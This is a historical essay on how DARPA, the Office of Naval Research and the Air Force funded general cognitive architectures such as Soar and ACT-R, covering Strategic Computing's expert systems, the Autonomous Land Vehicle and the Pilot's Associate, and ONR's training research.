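# How military research funding shaped the pursuit of general cognitive architectures

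## What is a general cognitive architecture, and why did its builders need defence money?

A cognitive architecture is the fixed part of a mind-like computer system: its memories, the cycle by which it chooses what to do next, and its means of learning. Everything else, from the rules of chess to the route to a particular office, is knowledge that people load into the system or that it acquires as it runs. Researchers hope a single architecture can support every kind of thinking. The two best known are Soar and ACT-R. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s, is meant to achieve general intelligence. ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, is meant to predict how people think, learn and make mistakes. The US Department of Defense paid for much of the American research on such systems, chiefly through the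 Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, called ARPA in some periods), the Office of Naval Research (ONR) and the Air Force.

### Architecture and knowledge

In *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996) express behaviour as architecture times content. Multiplication fits because an architecture with no knowledge does nothing. They compare an architecture to a word processor, which offers one fixed set of commands to people writing very different documents.

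Unlike a general cognitive architecture, MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built between 1972 and 1980, was designed for a single task. It applied a body of rules to a patient's symptoms to diagnose blood infections and recommend treatment, and it was of no use for anything else. But as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts, its builders kept the medical rules separate from the engine that applied them, and the engine without those rules became the basis of commercial tools for making other expert systems. A reusable engine is still not enough to make an architecture by the standard of Laird (2022), whose *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* asks for task-independent infrastructure that learns and encodes knowledge as well as applying it.

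*A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that there are around three hundred cognitive architectures and surveys 84 of them. The term is used loosely, and some developers apply it to systems that Laird would class as toolkits. The survey also distinguishes an architecture from the agents built on it. Rosie, an agent written in Soar, has a perceptual system for physical sensors, but Soar itself has none. Publications so often leave unclear whether a capability belongs to the architecture or the agent that Kotseruba and Tsotsos stopped trying to separate the two in their tables. This also makes it hard to judge what a sponsor got for its money, because a good demonstration may owe more to the knowledge that programmers put in than to the architecture.

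### One decision in Soar

Soar keeps a description of the current situation in working memory, including sensor readings, goals and intermediate results. It stores its skills in long-term memory as production rules, which are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match the contents of working memory. In each decision cycle, new perceptions come in and every rule that matches them fires in parallel. The resulting changes may trigger further rules, until no new ones match. At this stage the rules only propose operators, which are single mental or physical steps the system might take next, and record preferences among them. A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to select one operator, more rules carry it out, and Soar sends commands to the motors.

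Laird contrasts this with ordinary rule-based programs, which pick one rule per cycle and fire it. Each rule combines the reasons for considering an action, the reasons for preferring it and the action itself. Soar separates these three parts, so a programmer or the system's own learning can add each separately.

Lehman and colleagues work through the case of a baseball pitcher about to throw the first pitch of his career. In Soar's present vocabulary, working memory records that the batter is not out and bats left-handed, and that the day is sunny and windy. Long-term memory holds four rules that bear on the matter:

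- If the batter is not out, propose a curve ball.
- If the batter is not out and bats left-handed, propose a fast ball.
- If working memory holds both proposals, rank the curve ball above the fast ball.
- If the curve ball is the selected operator, send the command to throw it.

The first two rules fire together and produce two proposals. The third rule then matches and ranks the curve ball higher. No other rule can fire yet, so the decision procedure selects the curve ball. The fourth rule then sends the command, and the pitcher throws.

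Without the third rule, both proposals still appear, but the decision procedure has no basis for choosing between them, and Soar reaches an impasse. Impasses also arise when no rule proposes an operator, or when an operator stays selected because no rule specifies how to carry it out. Soar responds to every impasse by opening a substate, a subordinate workspace in which the task is to find the missing knowledge, and runs the same cycle of proposing, selecting and applying operators there.

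In the pitcher's substate, operators copy facts from the main state one at a time, in random order. Once they have copied both "left-handed" and "windy", these facts match a rule that holds a memory of an earlier game: on a windy day, a fast ball to a left-handed batter ended in a home run, the worst outcome for a pitch. Another operator turns that memory into a preference for the curve. The preference passes up to the main state and breaks the tie, the substate disappears, and the pitcher throws the curve.

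Soar also learns from the episode. Chunking, its built-in learning mechanism, traces back through the rules that fired in the substate to find the facts in the main state on which the result depended. It then stores a new rule, which is to prefer the curve ball when both pitches are proposed, the batter is left-handed and the day is windy. The rule omits the sunshine because it didn't affect the result. When the same situation recurs, this one rule fires in place of the whole search, so there is no impasse.

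This result is less impressive than it may seem. The model turned one home run on one windy day into a standing policy, and Lehman and colleagues concede that such a chunk may well be an overgeneralisation. They call chunking essentially deductive, meaning that it speeds up what the system could already work out slowly. They also wrote the remembered game into the model by hand. Later versions of Soar gained reinforcement learning and a memory that records each decision automatically, but in 1996 chunking was still the architecture's only learning mechanism, and researchers had to build every other kind of learning on top of it. The design was attractive because a few mechanisms could produce different abilities. If the substate had contained rules for imagining the outcome of each pitch, the same steps would have amounted to planning without a planning module, and chunking would have stored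 the lesson in the same way.

ACT-R also runs on production rules, but Anderson built it for another purpose. A good ACT-R model makes the mistakes that people make and takes as long over a task as they do. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, describe a set of modules, for vision, hand movement, goals and factual memory, each of which shows the rest of the system only the contents of a small buffer. Many rules may match those buffers, but only one fires per cycle, and a cycle stands for about 50 milliseconds of human thought. Each stored fact carries a number, its activation, which rises with use, and the higher the activation the quicker the retrieval, which is how the architecture comes to predict reaction times. Learning is more gradual than in Soar. A new Soar rule is available at once, whereas a new ACT-R rule starts weak and has to gain strength through repetition before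 it can compete with the rules it came from. In one application a researcher combined a model of driving with a model of dialling a telephone in order to predict how much the dialling would spoil the driving. (Confusingly, "chunk" in ACT-R means a stored fact.)

### Newell's case for one theory

Psychology already had reliable regularities and theories to explain them. Fitts's law, for example, predicts how long a person takes to move a pointer to a target from the target's distance and size. Another regularity is that the time needed to check an item against a memorised list increases linearly with the length of the list. Newell called the explanations of such findings microtheories. His complaint, as Lehman and colleagues report it, was that researchers develop each one without having to make it fit the others, not that any of them was false. A single mind produces all of the behaviour,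 so the mechanisms behind one regularity must be compatible with those behind the rest, and the only way to find out whether they are is to try to combine them in one architecture. By 1990 Newell was writing that unified theories of cognition "are within reach and we should strive to attain them," in a passage that Ritter and colleagues quote.

The argument does not show that the mind runs on a few shared mechanisms, because separate modules for language, vision and problem solving could each follow their own principles and still work together. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote and say that they prefer to look for a minimal common set, which is a research strategy rather than a finding. The later record on unification is also mixed. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that architects still disagreed about goals, structure and operation after forty years, but the builders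 of Soar, ACT-R and a third architecture, Sigma, saw enough resemblance among the three to draw up a common model in 2017.

The argument was expensive to act on. An architecture does nothing until someone puts knowledge into it, so researchers must build many models before they can judge it. When a model fails, the fault may lie in the knowledge rather than the architecture. A doctoral student with a small grant can develop a microtheory for a thesis, but a unified theory requires programmers, computers and a team that stays together for years, with no finished product to show at the end of any of them.

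Few American sponsors would pay for that. The Rockefeller Foundation put $7,500 into the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that launched artificial intelligence as a field. IBM encouraged some of the earliest work, but by about 1960 an internal report had strongly opposed broad support. That left the federal government, where AI funding came mostly from the military. In 1984, the first year in the National Research Council's figures, federal agencies spent $44.1 million on basic AI research. The Department of Defense supplied 73 per cent of it, and DARPA alone supplied about half.

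### How the sponsors worked

DARPA dates from 1958. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021) describes its purpose as developing technologies that keep the US military ahead. DARPA pursues this through programs with an end date. A program manager designs each program, chooses the teams and can end their funding. DARPA's web page *Our Research* (2016) reported about 100 program managers and roughly 250 programs, which lasted three to five years on average. When a program ends, the money goes to other priorities and the manager typically leaves. Managers serve limited terms in any case, and an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service overview emphasizes their autonomy.

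Those figures are recent, but Newell met the same pattern in the 1970s. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), committed $3 million a year for five years to speech understanding. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker. An advisory board that included Newell recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room and a limited number of speakers. Carnegie Mellon's entry, HARPY, came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully worked out the tests beforehand, and some of DARPA's own managers concluded that the program had failed. The agency dropped the five-year sequel Roberts had intended.

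ONR, later a sponsor of ACT-R, could support projects for far longer, often with much smaller sums. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, gave some examples in its report *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*. ONR had spent $279,866 over 14 years, or about $20,000 a year, on a study of how animals learn skilled movements, and had supported a radio astronomy project for 15 years. Both come from a list of projects that the Navy had just ruled out, so they may not be typical. Still, the auditors noted that most of the military's basic research projects received their money in instalments over a number of years, in some cases more than ten.

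The services also have their own laboratories, which do research and can oversee university contracts. The standard cover sheet on a defence-funded report has separate boxes for the organisations that sponsor and monitor the work. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom's *Soar* set out the architecture, and Stanford issued it as a report in 1986. The monitor listed for that report was the Air Force Avionics Laboratory.

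The budget category matters as well as the agency. Basic research money pays for understanding, with no particular use in view, while applied research money pays for progress on a stated need, and whoever stated it will want to see results. Officials have some latitude in deciding which is which, and the National Research Council calls the labels somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence. A general architecture doesn't fit neatly into either category. It addresses a basic scientific question, but it is also a running program, so a sponsor can always ask to see it do something useful.

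### From open grants to military relevance

Newell's research had depended on military money from the start. The Air Force, through the RAND Corporation, paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, the 1956 program by Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw that could prove theorems in logic. The Air Force and ONR also funded its successor, the General Problem Solver, an early attempt at a program that could handle more than one kind of problem. These efforts were small. Funding grew in 1962, when DARPA set up IPTO and began to concentrate money on MIT, Carnegie and, from 1963, Stanford.

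J. C. R. Licklider, IPTO's first director, justified AI as a key to better command-and-control systems, and defined it so broadly that it included theorem proving, language, graphics and much else. At MIT, a project on shared computing spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. According to the National Research Council, researchers such as Newell could regard their work for the first 10 to 15 years as essentially free from the demands of immediate applications. Newell, whom the arrangement suited very well, recalled in 1984 that DARPA had built up the field "in whatever fashion we thought best." *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020), a history of DARPA's part in the field, gives the same picture, but it takes the quotation and much of its wording from the council's account, so it adds little independent support.

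The freedom began to narrow in 1969. Roberts became director of IPTO and gave AI a formal program with its own budget line, which officials then had to defend to the Pentagon and Congress. That November, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, named after Senator Mike Mansfield, as Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969). It barred the use of money authorised by that act for any research project or study without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation."

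The National Research Council says the amendment quickly reduced some of the military's support for basic research. GAO's audit at the time suggests a milder effect. The military had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Of those, 220 involved money for fiscal year 1970, worth $8.8 million, or about 2 per cent of the year's total. DARPA disqualified none. Its director told Congress that the agency had already reviewed its projects for military value in 1967 and 1968. The auditors noted that DARPA had also interpreted the law more broadly than the services had, and they questioned, among other things, a project costing nearly $9.6 million to give behavioural scientists better computer tools. Officials in the services told the auditors that the right wording could make nearly any project look relevant.

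The full effect was probably larger than 2 per cent, because a count of cancelled projects leaves out the proposals that researchers no longer bothered to write. The restriction applied to one year's funds. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970), the act for the following year, required only a "potential relationship" to a military function in its clause on contractors' independent research. DARPA's immediate change was to require a section on military relevance in every request for a new or extended project from January 1970.

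Stronger pressure came in 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for the British research council. An American panel then raised some of the same questions about DARPA's program. The agency, soon under a new director, George Heilmeier, moved money from robotics to research with a defined mission. The Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robots, was among those that lost funding. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford kept most of theirs, but DARPA now wanted more interim reports and more tangible results from them.

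Newell and two students, Laird and Rosenbloom, began work on Soar around 1980 at one of the few universities where DARPA's support had held up. Soar had no obvious military function, but the project was still funded, and one of the contract numbers on the 1986 report dates from fiscal year 1981. Expert systems, however, were in fashion in AI. They were narrow, and a sponsor could watch them work. In 1983 DARPA gave them a prominent place in a billion-dollar plan for machine intelligence, which it budgeted as applied research.

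## What did DARPA's 1980s plan for machine intelligence ask for, and what did it get?

DARPA's plan, the Strategic Computing Initiative, ran from 1983 to 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) calculates its total cost as $1,000,417,775.68, using accounts that Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. DARPA spent the money on faster chips, computers with many processors working in parallel, and software for vision, speech understanding and reasoning. It aimed to combine these in machines that the armed services would use.

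Roland and Shiman began their history in 1992 at DARPA's request. The two sides spent months arguing over whether the historians owed the agency their best effort or a manuscript it found acceptable. A later office director, Howard Frank, decided that DARPA should not pay for the history, because a favourable one would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. Frank relented, then changed his mind again. Roland could not get a written promise of further money, so he ended the project early and finished the book without DARPA.

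The historians never saw all the files. They found more and better documents in former employees' garages, attics and basements than they got from DARPA, where people mostly laughed at their requests for e-mail. A review essay, *ARPA and SCI*, repeats a story from the book's notes in which the historians asked veterans of the program to name one document from it that a reader could take at face value, and nobody could think of one. The essay also quotes a 2018 paper by Azoulay and colleagues, who knew of no other academic researchers with internal access to DARPA's archives, so the account is hard to check. It relies on interviews with people who, in Roland's judgement, never lied but did not tell all they knew. In its favour, it is much more critical than commissioned histories usually are.

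### Selling the plan

Robert Kahn, who ran IPTO, thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were all due for large advances at about the same time, and that together they might produce intelligent machines. He also thought the country had more good computer researchers than it had funded since the cuts of the 1970s.

Alarm about Japan helped DARPA raise a billion dollars for the plan. Japan had announced its Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build computers for AI, largely in the hope of automatic translation. According to Roland and Shiman, many in Congress found this more alarming than the Soviet Union. Researchers were alarmed too, but they also saw a chance to get funding. The Reagan administration was raising defence spending, especially on military research, so money was available for work with a plausible military use. The plan was also meant to help industry. DARPA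 would put universities and companies on the same projects so that laboratory results became products. The Japanese threat turned out to be smaller than it had looked, and even some of the plan's supporters thought Japan had taken the wrong approach from the start. The American lead in AI and software grew over the decade, though Roland and Shiman credit many programs for this, not just DARPA's plan.

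Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, believed that Congress and the services would pay for things they could use, but not for a general base of technology. Kahn wanted to build that base and follow the research wherever it went. The plan that Lynn Conway wrote up in October 1983 included both men's ideas without reconciling them. It combined Kahn's pyramid, in which chips and tools supported computers, computers supported AI and AI supported applications, with Cooper's timeline, which set dates by which the applications would work. Work on all the layers began at once, so the people building the applications had to start before the research they were supposed to use had produced anything.

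DARPA's plan at first had three applications. The Air Force would get a Pilot's Associate, the Army an Autonomous Land Vehicle and the Navy a system for managing battles at sea. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* describes them as a way to get the services interested in AI. The Army had not asked for a land vehicle and was matched with one partly by accident. Kahn had proposed an underwater vehicle, which would not have had to deal with obstacles or terrain, but the Navy already had highly classified programs in underwater navigation, so he reluctantly agreed to a land vehicle.

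### The generic expert system

All three applications depended on expert systems like MYCIN. Programmers had already reused MYCIN's engine as a "shell" for other subjects, but Kahn wanted much more general, off-the-shelf software that a programmer could apply to any military task by loading the relevant knowledge.

Roland and Shiman coined the phrase "generic expert system" for this. Saul Amarel, who succeeded Kahn, told them it was a contradiction in terms, since an expert is always an expert in something. They reply that a person can learn to reason and then learn a subject. The generic expert system was the part of the plan closest to a general cognitive architecture. Like Soar, which also had military contracts in these years, it separated a fixed mechanism from the knowledge put into it. But DARPA's contractors started from a list of features rather than from a theory of how one mind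 does everything, which was where Soar's designers had begun.

By the early 1990s, DARPA wanted several cooperating expert systems that would have 30,000 rules and fire 12,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and fired 50 to 100 a second, so DARPA was asking for fifteen times as many rules and at least 120 times the speed.

DARPA's plan seemed less wild in 1983 than it does now. By the middle of the decade, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation estimated that it was saving $40 million a year with XCON, an expert system for configuring customers' orders. Early systems had also run on very slow machines, so it was natural to blame their limits on the hardware.

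DARPA gave the job to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two young companies a few miles apart in California. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the leading figure in expert systems, had helped found Teknowledge and sat on IntelliCorp's board. IntelliCorp had recently been selling gene-cloning software under a different company name. Its $1,286,781 contract called for a tool that could keep its stored beliefs consistent, fall back on default assumptions, pursue several hypotheses at once, plan its own work and explain its conclusions. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities before, but nobody had combined them all in one program.

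This attempt also failed. Teknowledge delivered its system, ABE, late and without many of the promised abilities. Engineers used it to model parts of the Pilot's Associate, but the company could not sell it. At IntelliCorp, the research director, Richard Fikes, left in October 1987, and the remaining researchers worked on separate parts that nobody made work together. Both firms went back to writing custom systems for individual clients, and the builders of DARPA's applications did much the same.

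The hardware arrived early. DARPA had promised a computer that could do a billion arithmetic operations a second by 1992. It helped pay for the Connection Machine, a parallel computer whose second model had 64,000 simple processors. By 1988 that model was sustaining two to ten billion operations a second on large problems.

Faster computers did not help much, because rules were slow to write as well as slow to run. MYCIN's 475 rules had taken twenty person-years. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years on any computer. DARPA knew about this bottleneck and paid for research on acquiring knowledge more quickly, but interviewing specialists remained long and tedious, and programmers had to begin again with every new field. Theorists had also shown in the early 1970s that some problems become harder so quickly as they grow that extra memory and processing power cannot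 keep up. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the work at Teknowledge, wrote in 1992 that the field still had no theory of how to organise knowledge so that a rule-based system could grow and stay intelligible. The new machines were also poorly suited to the task, because much symbolic reasoning goes one step at a time and programmers struggled to divide it among thousands of processors.

In speech recognition, by contrast, the extra computing power helped. Researchers had statistical methods that could estimate from recordings which sounds and sequences of words were likely, and faster machines let them use those methods on larger vocabularies. By the end of the program, their systems could recognise continuous speech from any speaker in moderate noise, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Lawrence Roberts had wanted roughly that from DARPA's earlier speech program, before Newell and his fellow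 advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager behind the vehicle, set its milestones by asking vision researchers what they could achieve and adding about 20 per cent. They objected, and he settled for somewhat less. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, but suitable computers could then run 30 to 40 million. In August 1984 it gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million over 42 months to build the vehicle and fit it with whatever the researchers produced.

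Martin's engineers put a fibreglass box, ten feet high and fourteen feet long, on an eight-wheeled chassis with a diesel engine. A video camera looked out of the front. The software had three main parts:

- **Vision** found the edges of the road in each image, calculated a line of points down the middle and passed the list on as a "scene model".
- **Reasoning** compared each scene model with earlier ones. If the model looked reliable, it plotted a path from it. If not, it made up a substitute from stored data.
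- **Control** compared the vehicle's actual course with the plotted path and corrected the steering and speed.

In the first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle only had to follow a fairly straight road near Denver. It covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, or about 3.5 kilometres an hour, a slow walking pace. DARPA said this was a hundred times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. The vehicle drove by sight for 870 metres, or 86 per cent of the distance, above the 75 per cent DARPA required. Its Reasoning system overrode its Vision system eighteen times.

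Reliable driving then proved harder than anyone had expected. Mud tracked onto the tarmac by other vehicles interfered with the system, as did shadows, repair patches and low autumn sun glinting off pebbles. There was no general method for following a road, let alone for vision as a whole. One road-following program that had worked in the laboratory calculated, when tested outdoors, that the road had folded back under itself. Its replacement assumed that the ground was flat and failed when it wasn't. A third program handled hills but not curves, and a fourth handled both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

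The engineers also had little time to look for one. DARPA kept adding public demonstrations, and Martin ran more than 400 tests in the two months before one of them. The company chose safe, off-the-shelf methods that would get it through the next event. University researchers who were supposed to test new software on the vehicle found it in use. They also could not easily send their programs remotely, because Martin's computers ran a different operating system and were not connected to the ARPANET, DARPA's own network.

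The vehicle's performance did improve. In August 1987 it made the first cross-country drive in which a machine chose its own route, using a digital map and its sensors. In off-road trials over the following year it reached 5 kilometres an hour and completed about 75 per cent of its test runs, mostly around isolated obstacles. On the road in November 1987 it averaged 14 kilometres an hour and reached 20, though its chassis was capable of 72 on a good surface. It could steer around plastic dustbins at up to 8 kilometres an hour.

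The day after that demonstration, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers reviewed the program. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's efforts but called the project "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, but few researchers used it. DARPA cancelled the program in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase. The Army did not save the program, because it still had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA had also funded Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's converted van, as a cheaper place to try out risky ideas. Navlab survived and led to a series of successors.

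### Advisers for pilots and admirals

The Pilot's Associate was a software co-pilot for a fighter aircraft. Its five expert systems would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft's condition, assess the situation outside, propose tactics and interact with the pilot. In February 1986 DARPA chose two teams, led by Lockheed-Georgia for $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft for $8.8 million. Each company paid half of its team's costs, hoping for an edge in the competition to build the next fighter.

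Lockheed's engineers had specified in detail how the five systems would exchange information. When they first connected the systems, the messages went through correctly, but the pilot got conflicting advice because each system was following its own strategy. In a hypothetical case, the tactics planner might recommend turning to meet a threat while the mission planner recommended holding course to save fuel. Each recommendation could be right for its own system's aim, but neither system could determine which aim took priority.

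To fix this, the team used a shared map of the flight's goals and the plans for achieving them, which it called a plan-and-goal graph. All five systems now used the same goals and strategy to decide what the pilot needed to know and what action to suggest. The graph also covered the pilot's intentions, which the software tried to infer from his or her actions so that it could plan accordingly.

This engineering project had the problem that Newell complained about in microtheories. Five teams had built five components without having to make them fit together, and the misfit showed only when somebody tried to run them as one mind. In Soar, every proposal goes through the same decision procedure, so the conflict would at least have appeared as an impasse, though somebody would still have had to supply the knowledge of which aim mattered more.

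The graph solved that problem but did not produce a working co-pilot. Among other things, nobody had a general way for software to reason about geometry, which it needed to recognise an enemy's manoeuvre and project where it would lead. The program's managers wrote in 1991 that building such a system had exposed many gaps in the technology. The project produced some useful components, but DARPA ended it without a finished product.

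The Navy project, which had a narrower task, did better. At Pearl Harbor, DARPA installed a test system in a room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters and gave it the same data the headquarters received. Naval officers set the requirements, tried each version and reported its faults. By 1987, one of its expert systems, which tracked the readiness of ships and helped assign them, could do in ninety minutes what took the staff fifteen hours. Roland and Shiman consider the Navy project the most successful of the original applications.

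Secrecy complicated work on a second Navy system, intended for use aboard an aircraft carrier. Carnegie Mellon's researchers had no security clearance and did not want one, so the Navy removed all the classified knowledge before sending the system back to them for improvement. The researchers had to guess what was missing and develop the program with made-up data.

### Schwartz's cuts and the turn to supercomputers

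Strategic Computing was short of money well before DARPA lost faith in the plan. The administration had asked for $142 million for fiscal year 1986, but Congress made deficit cuts and set aside $12 million for a computing centre at Syracuse University, which left about $104 million. President Reagan had exempted his missile defence program from the cuts, so other military research absorbed more of them.

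Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in the autumn of 1987. He thought the agency had been behaving like a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles towards it whatever the current. He preferred to surf, which meant watching for a technology that was already advancing and putting DARPA's modest funds behind it. He did not consider AI impossible in principle, but he compared pursuing it with current ideas to rowing to the moon. He had written that expert systems in particular succeeded through clever programming for narrow tasks, not through any general principle of intelligence.

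On his first trip to the West Coast, Schwartz sat at one end of a hotel dining hall and had each project leader stand at the other end and justify their funding in fifteen minutes or less. Fikes called it "Kafkaesque". At Carnegie Mellon, Newell and his colleague Raj Reddy presented three years of measured progress in speech, language and autonomous driving. Schwartz told them he saw no improvement because he "didn't see any new ideas". Feigenbaum, however, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

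The office's spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz let the work at Teknowledge and IntelliCorp run out and cut the annual budget for expert systems from $5.2 million to $3 million by 1990. But he gave more to speech recognition and Navlab, and he started small programs in machine learning and in neural modelling, an approach that had received little attention under Strategic Computing. Robert Simpson, who managed part of the AI program, protested that the price of a single bomber would fund the whole field for a decade. Schwartz's superior later restored much of the money for basic research.

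Schwartz chose to back parallel computing. Stephen Squires, who ran that part of the program, and Danny Hillis, who invented the Connection Machine, had both begun by looking for machines that could support AI. By 1987 Squires instead wanted a computer that could do a trillion arithmetic operations a second, and he found customers for it in large-scale scientific computing. His 1989 draft plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing moved machine intelligence from its own level in the pyramid to "software". DARPA never released that plan. Congress passed the High Performance Computing Act in 1991, and DARPA split its computing office into one for hardware and another for software. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, almost unnoticed according to Roland and Shiman.

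DARPA did not formally report the program's results to Congress, and Congress did not ask it to. Roland and Shiman think the program probably spent its money at least as well as most government research programs, and they credit it with proving that parallel machines could do practical work. But they describe it as "a pot of money" for the field, because the coordinated effort towards machine intelligence never came together.

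### DART and the claim of repayment

Defenders of the spending point to DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. Before a military force moves overseas, planners have to check that the ships, aircraft and ports can handle everything in the order the plan requires. DART did this for human-written plans, using databases and checking routines written by experts. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* reports that during the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War, DART cut the time for a feasibility estimate from four days to hours.

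Claims about DART's value vary. Roland and Shiman report the claim that its use in the war justified everything spent on AI under Strategic Computing. *ARPA and SCI* retells this as a saving larger than the cost of the entire program, which was much more than the cost of its AI work. It then quotes a stronger claim from a 2002 article by Hedberg, that DART repaid thirty years of DARPA's investment in AI within a few months. Hedberg's source is Victor Reis, who was DARPA's director at the time and had an interest in its being true.

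None of these accounts gives a figure for the savings or explains how anyone calculated them. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, which is generous to DARPA throughout, says only that they were significant. An estimate would have to compare the deployment's actual cost with its likely cost under the old methods, and a faster check saves money only if planners then do something differently. The claim could still be true, because moving an army is so expensive that a small gain in efficiency could cover a research budget. The review essay points out that savings on that scale may reveal more about the price of war, or the state of military logistics, than about AI.

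Sources disagree about which program should get the credit for DART. Roland and Shiman list it among Strategic Computing's applications, but *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* assigns it to a planning initiative that DARPA set up afterwards with an Air Force laboratory. DART was a specialised tool for one step in a logistics process. If it did repay the investment, it did so without the generic expert system on which DARPA had based the plan.

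## Why did the Navy pay for theories of the human mind?

While DARPA was building software to advise pilots and admirals, the Office of Naval Research (ONR) was paying psychologists to find out how people learn difficult jobs. The Navy spent more than $5 billion a year on training in the mid-1980s, and ONR thought a good theory of the mind would help the Navy get more for that money. Chipman, Davis and Shafto made this case in *Personnel and Training Research Program* (1986), published in ONR's own magazine. Susan Chipman was managing ONR's cognitive science program by 1993 and still managed it in 2004. Her articles explain ONR's reasons in detail, but she wrote them as an official with a budget to defend.

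### A tenth of one per cent

ONR's research on personnel and training cost roughly $5 million a year, about 0.1 per cent of the training budget. Strategic Computing averaged about twenty times as much. Chipman, Davis and Shafto argued that better training would repay the investment many times over, though they did not try to calculate the return.

Dropout rates of 30 per cent were not uncommon in Navy courses. The Navy wanted 600 ships and increasingly technical equipment, while the number of young people it could recruit was falling. Sailors who finished their courses also struggled. In one study, gunner's mates had to work out which of about twenty modules in a ship's gun was faulty, and they could have done much better.

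ONR saw its best hope in one-to-one tutoring. Researchers had estimated that a human tutor raised performance by two standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 98 per cent of a conventional class. John Anderson, the psychologist behind ACT-R, had found that students with a human tutor learned the programming language LISP in 11 hours, while a class with homework took 43 hours to reach the same level. The Navy could not afford a tutor for every trainee, and many of its people were at sea, so ONR wanted to know whether a computer could do part of a tutor's job.

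A tutoring program would need a detailed account of the skill it taught, or it could not identify what a trainee had misunderstood. Most experimental psychology was little help. Some psychologists hoped to study simple parts of the mind in isolation, with tasks such as memorising pairs of nonsense syllables. But people invented pictures and word games to help them remember, so even this task measured strategies as well as memory. ONR decided to study complex performance directly.

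The Navy also favoured theories in the form of computer programs. A program that can do a task shows that the theory behind it is sufficient for the task, and writing one exposes steps that a verbal theory leaves out. Mary Riley, at the University of California, San Diego, wrote three programs that solved problems from the Navy's basic electricity course. One could reason that the currents in parallel branches must add up to the total, while another had only disconnected rules. Both solved every problem on the course's tests. The third confused voltage drops with resistances, as some students did, and still scored 84 per cent. A sailor could evidently pass without understanding much about circuits. When Riley asked real students about cause and effect, such as what happens to the current if a resistor's value goes up, very many of them failed.

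Chipman (1993), in *Language Research Sponsored by ONR*, described the Office of Naval Research's program as the first government research program labeled "cognitive science". She judged proposals partly on merit and partly on how well they fit her existing projects, because she thought a cluster of related projects was more likely to affect Navy practice than scattered ones.

### The contracts behind ACT-R

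ACT-R grew out of a model of how people remember facts, which Anderson and Gordon Bower published in 1973. Three years later Anderson added production rules, so that the theory could cover skills too, and called it ACT. Anderson, Kline and Beasley (1978), in *A Theory of the Acquisition of Cognitive Skills*, carried the work further at Yale under an ONR contract. Their program could change its own rules in five ways:

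- **Designation:** one rule creates another, for instance when the system turns an instruction into a procedure.
- **Strengthening:** a rule that succeeds gains more influence, which is how a skill gradually becomes automatic.
- **Generalisation:** a rule spreads to cases beyond those it was written for.
- **Discrimination:** a rule that has spread too far becomes narrower, as when a child stops adding "s" to every noun.
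- **Composition:** several rules merge into one. This would explain why people often stick to a practised method when a shorter one is available.

Chunking was Soar's only mechanism for all of this. Anderson started from what psychologists had observed about learning and added a mechanism wherever the evidence seemed to require one.

ONR kept funding Anderson's work, and because its contract numbers include the fiscal year of issue, the acknowledgements in his publications give a rough history of the money. *A General Learning Theory and its application to Schema Abstraction* (Anderson, Kline and Beasley, 1979) cites a contract from 1978, by which time Anderson had moved to Carnegie Mellon. *Acquisition of Problem-Solving* (Neves, 1980) cites the same contract. *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1981) cites one from 1981, a technical report (Anderson, 1986) cites one from 1984, and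 an article (Anderson, 1993) cites one from 1990.

ONR shared the cost of the 1979 report with the National Institute of Education and the cost of the 1993 article with the National Science Foundation. The Army Research Institute supported related work in between. But Chipman, Davis and Shafto wrote that ONR had supported the creation of ACT through 1980, and the early contracts confirm this. They also called ACT the most complete and adequate cognitive theory anyone had proposed, though their office was paying for it.

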